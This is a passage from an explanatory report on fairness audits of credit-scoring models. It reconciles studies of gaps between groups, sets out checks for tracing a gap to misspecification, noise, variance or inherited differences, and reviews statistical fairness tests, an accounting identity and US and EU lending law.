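A single model could produce several of these results. Interest rates depend on the level of each person's predicted risk, but AUC within a group does not. The mortgage study's wider gap in interest rates is therefore compatible with Blattner and Nelson's stable gap in AUC.

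How much a new model can improve predictions depends on the model it replaces. A more flexible model can add little except interactions to a logit with binned variables. A commercial score leaves more room for improvement, because a new model can also benefit from recent data and different variables. This may be one reason Albanesi and Vamossy found larger improvements for under-served groups than Blattner and Nelson did. But Blattner and Nelson also used VantageScore as a benchmark, and their boosted trees narrowed its AUC gap only from 0.055 to 0.047. The difference between mortgage applicants and the general population, which includes people already in default, probably also matters.

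The new models received no new kinds of records, such as bank transactions, so they could only make better use of what was already in credit files or tax returns. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the approval gap for minority applicants would fall by about half if scores contained more information about them. A lender could not expect that result from installing a better algorithm. Albanesi and Vamossy show that existing scores may be much less accurate than the files allow, but even with their model, an AUC gap of 0.029 remained for minority borrowers and 0.053 for low-income ones.

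A new model's effect on a group also depends on where the group's members lie in the data. In the mortgage study, minority borrowers were more common where the flexible model raised predicted risk most. Young people gained in Albanesi and Vamossy's study because the new model penalised short credit histories less than the commercial score did. In the tax study, middle-income people lost because their returns had the most predictable errors.

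The difference in populations helps to reconcile the two results that seem most opposed. Albanesi and Vamossy found that minority borrowers gained standing in the general population but lost standing among people with mortgages, the only group in the mortgage study. For that group, the two studies agree on the direction of the change, although one measured rank and the other predicted risk.

Another difficulty with the credit studies is that a score can influence the outcome it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) compares people just on either side of the cutoff for counting two credit inquiries as one. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It did not affect default among people with clean records, but it raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with past problems on file. In the second group, at least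 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling.

Measures such as AUC count the defaults that a credit score causes as successful predictions. In tests on past records, this may favour the commercial score lenders used at the time over a new, unused model. The distortion would be greatest for groups with more past defaults on file, in these studies minority and low-income borrowers.

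## Tests that attribute a gap in a given model

An auditor usually has to explain a gap in one model. If the auditor has the model, its training data, and a separate test sample that records each person's predictors, outcome and protected attribute, five checks can narrow down the cause. The result of one check often determines how to interpret the next.

### Average errors and calibration

The auditor starts by comparing each group's average prediction with its average outcome. If they match in both groups, the prediction gap equals the real difference in outcomes. If they don't, the model may have the wrong form, its predictors may be noisy or incomplete, or the mismatch may be due to chance.

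Small errors are hard to detect. In the lending example, the straight line overestimates group B's risk by 0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 borrowers from group B, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.3 points, so the auditor would probably miss it. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 points would take about 18,000 borrowers.

Checking calibration can reveal errors that cancel out in a group's average. The auditor compares the groups' default rates at each score. If the scores are wrong in the same way for both groups, a single correction curve can fix them for everyone. For example, raising the line's middle prediction from 16.4% to 20% and lowering the other two slightly turns it into the best possible predictor. If people with the same score default at different rates depending on their group, the score lacks some information that group membership carries. A better model may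 be able to extract that information from the existing predictors.

Both comparisons rely on the recorded outcomes, so biased labels can hide a problem. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) discusses an American programme that used predicted healthcare costs to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted costs well for every group. But Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care made their costs a poor measure of their needs. An auditor could detect this only by comparing the scores with a less biased measure of health.

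### A flexible model with the same predictors

Next, the auditor trains a well-tuned flexible model, such as boosted trees, on the same predictors and compares each group's error on the test sample under the two models. If one group's error falls much more than the other's, the original model probably fitted that group poorly.

Because both models predict the same people's outcomes, the auditor can subtract the flexible model's squared error from the line's for each person, which removes most of the noise. At the middle income level in the lending example, the line's squared error has a standard deviation of 0.27, while the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so a much smaller sample is enough.

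A flexible model's error on its training data understates its error on new data, and tuning the model only for overall accuracy can make it fit the minority worse. If the flexible model has lower error than the original on new data, the original didn't use all the information in the predictors. If it doesn't, the original may already be close to the best possible predictor, or the flexible model may have had too little training data.

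Lower errors do not show that the original model had the wrong curve, because the flexible model may have improved by inferring people's group.

### Adding the protected attribute

To investigate this, the auditor retrains the flexible model with the protected attribute as an extra input, for testing only. If the predictions shift, group membership helps to predict the outcome even among people with the same predictor values. As in the mortgage study, the shift does not show whether group membership itself affects the outcome or the predictors are noisy or incomplete.

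Adding the attribute to the simple model instead would be a mistake. In the earlier example where y = x² and x has variance 1 in one group and 4 in the other, group membership has no effect of its own. Yet a straight line with a group term gives the group a coefficient of 3, rather than the zero a quadratic model gives, because the term absorbs the line's misfit. Similarly, in the mortgage study, the share of the improvement credited to race depended on whether the researchers added race or flexibility first.

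Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, tried this check on a US census survey. For nearly every group, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance. It made less difference to predictions of who earned more than $50,000.

A flexible model may make little use of an added input, especially if it matters for only a few people. In the income task, scores for people recorded as "Other" remained miscalibrated after the researchers added race and ethnicity, but training a separate model for each group reduced the problem. An auditor who finds no shift after adding an input should therefore also try separate models.

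Adding group membership to a model is particularly risky when the labels are biased. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but one has 20% lower recorded costs because its members have less access to care. A model that predicts costs from illness alone gives equally ill people the same score. Adding group membership makes the cost predictions more accurate by lowering the disadvantaged group's scores and raising the other group's, so allocating care by those scores becomes less fair.

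### Predicting the protected attribute

The auditor then trains a model to predict the protected attribute from the predictors. If this model succeeds, the original model could be triangulating the attribute, though it may not be.

Pfohl and colleagues point out that if the predictors identify the group almost perfectly, the best models with and without the attribute make nearly the same predictions. In the previous check, adding the attribute would then change little even if the group has a large effect of its own.

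| | Predictors identify the group poorly | Predictors identify the group well |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the attribute shifts predictions | The group has its own effect, or predictors are noisy or missing | The model probably fits badly or overfits |
| Adding the attribute changes little | The groups differ mainly in their predictors | Either the groups differ only in their predictors, or the model is triangulating |

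R² is a better measure of success here than AUC, which was high in the mortgage data even though the predictors could recover little of a uniform group effect.

### More training data

Finally, the auditor retrains the model on samples of different sizes. Doubling the sample roughly halves the variance, so two sizes are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose the gap in squared error is 0.020 with 10,000 loans and 0.014 with 20,000. The fall of 0.006 implies that variance accounted for 0.012 of the original gap, and the other 0.008 would remain with unlimited data. If no new records are available, the auditor can train on half the existing ones and then on all of them.

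This method overstates the role of variance if the model also becomes more detailed as the sample grows, because the model's bias then falls too. Only the earlier checks can help show how much of the remaining gap comes from the model's form and how much comes from noise.

The larger sample should keep the groups in the same proportions. In the lending example, the line's error for group B shrinks as that group's share of the sample grows. An auditor who added only group B's records might therefore attribute the improvement to the larger sample, even though the line would still have the wrong shape and its error for group A would have grown.

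### Formal tests for credit scores

Some differences between groups arise by chance. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, the economists Christophe Hurlin, Christophe Pérignon and Sébastien Saurin propose statistical tests for deciding when a difference is too large for that explanation. Each test starts from the hypothesis that a model is fair in a particular sense:

- Statistical parity: the groups have the same approval rate.
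- Conditional statistical parity: the groups have the same approval rate among similar applicants.
- Equal odds: the groups have the same approval rate among people who repay, and the same rate among people who default.
- Sufficiency: people in the same risk class default at the same rate whichever group they belong to.

The researchers also test the two halves of equal odds separately.

For statistical parity, the test counts the approved and rejected people in each group and compares these numbers with those expected if approval were unrelated to group:

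F = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The other tests add up the same quantity over several tables, such as one for people who repaid and one for people who defaulted. The auditor rejects the hypothesis of fairness if chance would produce an F that large less than 5% of the time.

The researchers applied the tests to the 1970s German Credit data, in which women received 310 of the 1,000 loans. They trained six types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks. When the models used gender, most of the tests rejected the hypothesis that the model was fair. When the models did not use gender, most of the tests did not reject it, but the neural network still failed both parity tests, with p-values of about 0.01.

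A model can fail the parity test without being wrong about anyone. In this dataset, 109 women and 191 men defaulted. A model that rejected exactly those people would have an F of 5.7, above the critical value of 3.84, and so would fail the parity test. It would pass the equal-odds test because it would make no errors.

The results also depended on tuning. Two decision trees that differed only in the range of settings the researchers searched had accuracies of 81.5% and 79.0%. The less accurate one failed almost every fairness test. The researchers then tried 891 combinations of settings and found 33 trees that failed the parity test and had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92. That is 3.7% of the total, which is unsurprising because the test wrongly rejects 5% of fair models on average. Some trees outside that AUC range may also have failed.

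To find the variables responsible, the researchers set one predictor to the same value for everyone, recalculate the decisions without retraining the model, and repeat the fairness test. They do this for each possible value of the predictor. If any value raises the p-value above 5%, they call the predictor a candidate variable. For the tree that failed, they found six:

- loan duration
- credit history
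- loan purpose
- savings
- account status
- whether the applicant had a telephone

The telephone variable was only weakly related to gender or default. Treating everyone as having no telephone raised the p-value for statistical parity from 0.02 to 0.52, while the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833.

Removing a variable and retraining was less reliable. The tree still failed the parity test after the researchers removed credit history, purpose or savings, probably because other predictors replaced them. Removing account status reduced the AUC to 0.673.

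Testing a candidate variable can identify where a gap enters a model, but not why. In the lending example, giving everyone the same income would close the gap in approvals whether the gap came from the straight line or from real differences in risk. The method can also exaggerate small changes. If the tree approved about 70% of applicants, approving four more women would have raised its p-value above 5%. The researchers also tested these models on the same loans they used for training.

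They avoided that problem in a second dataset, which covered Taiwanese credit card customers in 2005, by training on 17,408 people and testing on 8,575. Only boosted trees and the neural network failed the parity test, and boosted trees also failed the test of approval rates among people who repaid. Setting the previous payment to one value for everyone fixed both of the boosted trees' failures, and the AUC fell only from 0.770 to 0.767.

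A p-value depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the gap. In German Credit, approval rates must differ by about 6 percentage points to fail the parity test, but in the Taiwanese test sample about 2 points would be enough. A lender with a million applicants, half from each group, could fail with a difference of 0.2 points. Auditors should therefore report the size of the gap along with the p-value.

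### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways in which groups can differ and found that even with unlimited and representative data, the best possible predictor did not guarantee equal performance in any of them. Auditors nevertheless often treat unequal accuracy as evidence that a model is unfair to the group with the larger errors.

For example, the groups may differ in their predictor values but have the same risk at any given value, as in the lending example. Or a disease may be more common in one group but cause the same symptoms in both. In either case, one group may contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

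One proposed test checks whether differences in the predictors explain why a model performs differently on a group than on the whole population. The auditor weights each person in the population by the probability that someone with their predictors belongs to the group. The weighted population then has the same distribution of predictors as the group. If the model performs equally well on the weighted population and the group, the difference in predictors explains the gap.

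The researchers acknowledge that this does not show that the model fits well. In the y = x² example, the flat line makes the same error for everyone with a given x. The weighted comparison would therefore find no unexplained difference, even though the line is wrong on average about both groups. The auditor should first compare the model with a flexible one.

None of these comparisons is reliable if inclusion in the sample depends on the outcome and also on the predictors or the group, because a model can then be calibrated in both groups within the sample but not in the wider population. This is a risk when lenders approve people using information about default that the records lack.

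### An accounting identity for error rates and calibration

For yes-or-no outcomes, Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an exact link between calibration and the unequal error rates that accurate scores usually produce. They assume that scores are calibrated overall, meaning that 20% of all people with a score of 20% default, though the rate may differ between groups. In the lending example, their identity is:

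miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(group B | default) − P(group B | repay)]

Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' default rates at the same score. Imbalance is the difference between their average scores among people with the same outcome. Both sum these differences across scores or outcomes, giving more weight to those that are common and include many people from each group.

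In the lending example, group B accounts for 57.1% of defaulters and 48.5% of people who repay. The table compares the best possible predictor with a model that gives everyone the average risk of 17.5%.

| | Same risk for everyone | Best possible predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.1444 | 0.1425 |
| Miscalibration | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Imbalance | 0 | 0.0123 |
| Total | 0.0125 | 0.0123 |

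The best possible predictor is perfectly calibrated, but among people who repay, its average score is 20.0% in group B and 14.7% in group A. An auditor who saw only this gap might blame the model's form, even though no other way of using income would be more accurate.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate model has less total unfairness. They confirmed this relationship on four public datasets, including COMPAS (2013–14). Methods designed to reduce one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness grew when the methods reduced accuracy.

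However, the total is a limited measure of fairness because positive and negative terms can cancel, so a small total may hide large problems. In the lending example, the best use of income lowers the total by only 1.3% but replaces one kind of unfairness with another.

The identity also cannot show where a gap comes from, because mean squared error includes both noise and errors from the model's form. In their experiments, the researchers recalibrated every model before measuring it. Recalibrating the straight line in the lending example would remove the error an auditor was looking for.

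For outcomes that can take many values, such as income, greater accuracy can increase the total. An imperfect model can also satisfy both fairness conditions when the groups' average outcomes differ, which is impossible for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Matching remedies to causes

If the checks point to one main cause, the auditor can recommend a remedy.

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Remedy |
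|---|---|---|
| A flexible model reduces the mean error gap, and adding the attribute to it changes little | Misspecification | Use a more flexible form |
| Errors remain unequal with a flexible model and plenty of data | Unequal noise | Collect new or better-measured variables |
| The gap shrinks as the training sample grows | Variance | Collect more data, especially for the smaller group |
| Mean errors are near zero, scores are calibrated within groups, and a prediction gap remains | Inherited gap | Decide whether to change the cut-offs or the permitted predictors |

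The first row applies only if the predictors do not identify the group well, since otherwise the flexible model could be using them to triangulate group membership. Even when misspecification is the cause, correcting it may widen the prediction gap.

New variables help only if they are informative about the group whose outcomes are harder to predict. If adding the protected attribute still changes predictions after the lender has collected better variables, group membership may have its own effect. The lender must then decide whether its model should reflect that effect.

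Better statistics cannot determine what a lender should do about an inherited gap. Separate cut-offs for each group can equalise approval rates among people who would repay, but the lender then holds the groups to different standards of risk. Excluding a predictor can narrow the gap, but it discards information and may make predictions too high or too low on average for a group. A lender can also search for a model with a smaller gap among those that are about equally accurate.

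The law limits both the tests and the remedies. In the United States, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) says the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports a second lawsuit against it. The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which Meursault and colleagues had suggested using to introduce separate cut-offs. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026)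 describes a challenge to one such state rule. For loans other than mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about characteristics such as race, but the Federal Reserve Board (2003) made an exception for self-tests. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the results of voluntary self-tests can be legally privileged if the lender takes corrective action. BankersOnline, a trade site, notes that this privilege does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which would exclude most of the checks described here. In the European Union, the AI Act approved in 2024 classes credit scoring as high-risk, partly because it may perpetuate historical discrimination or create new forms of it. The 2024 text also allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as race, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
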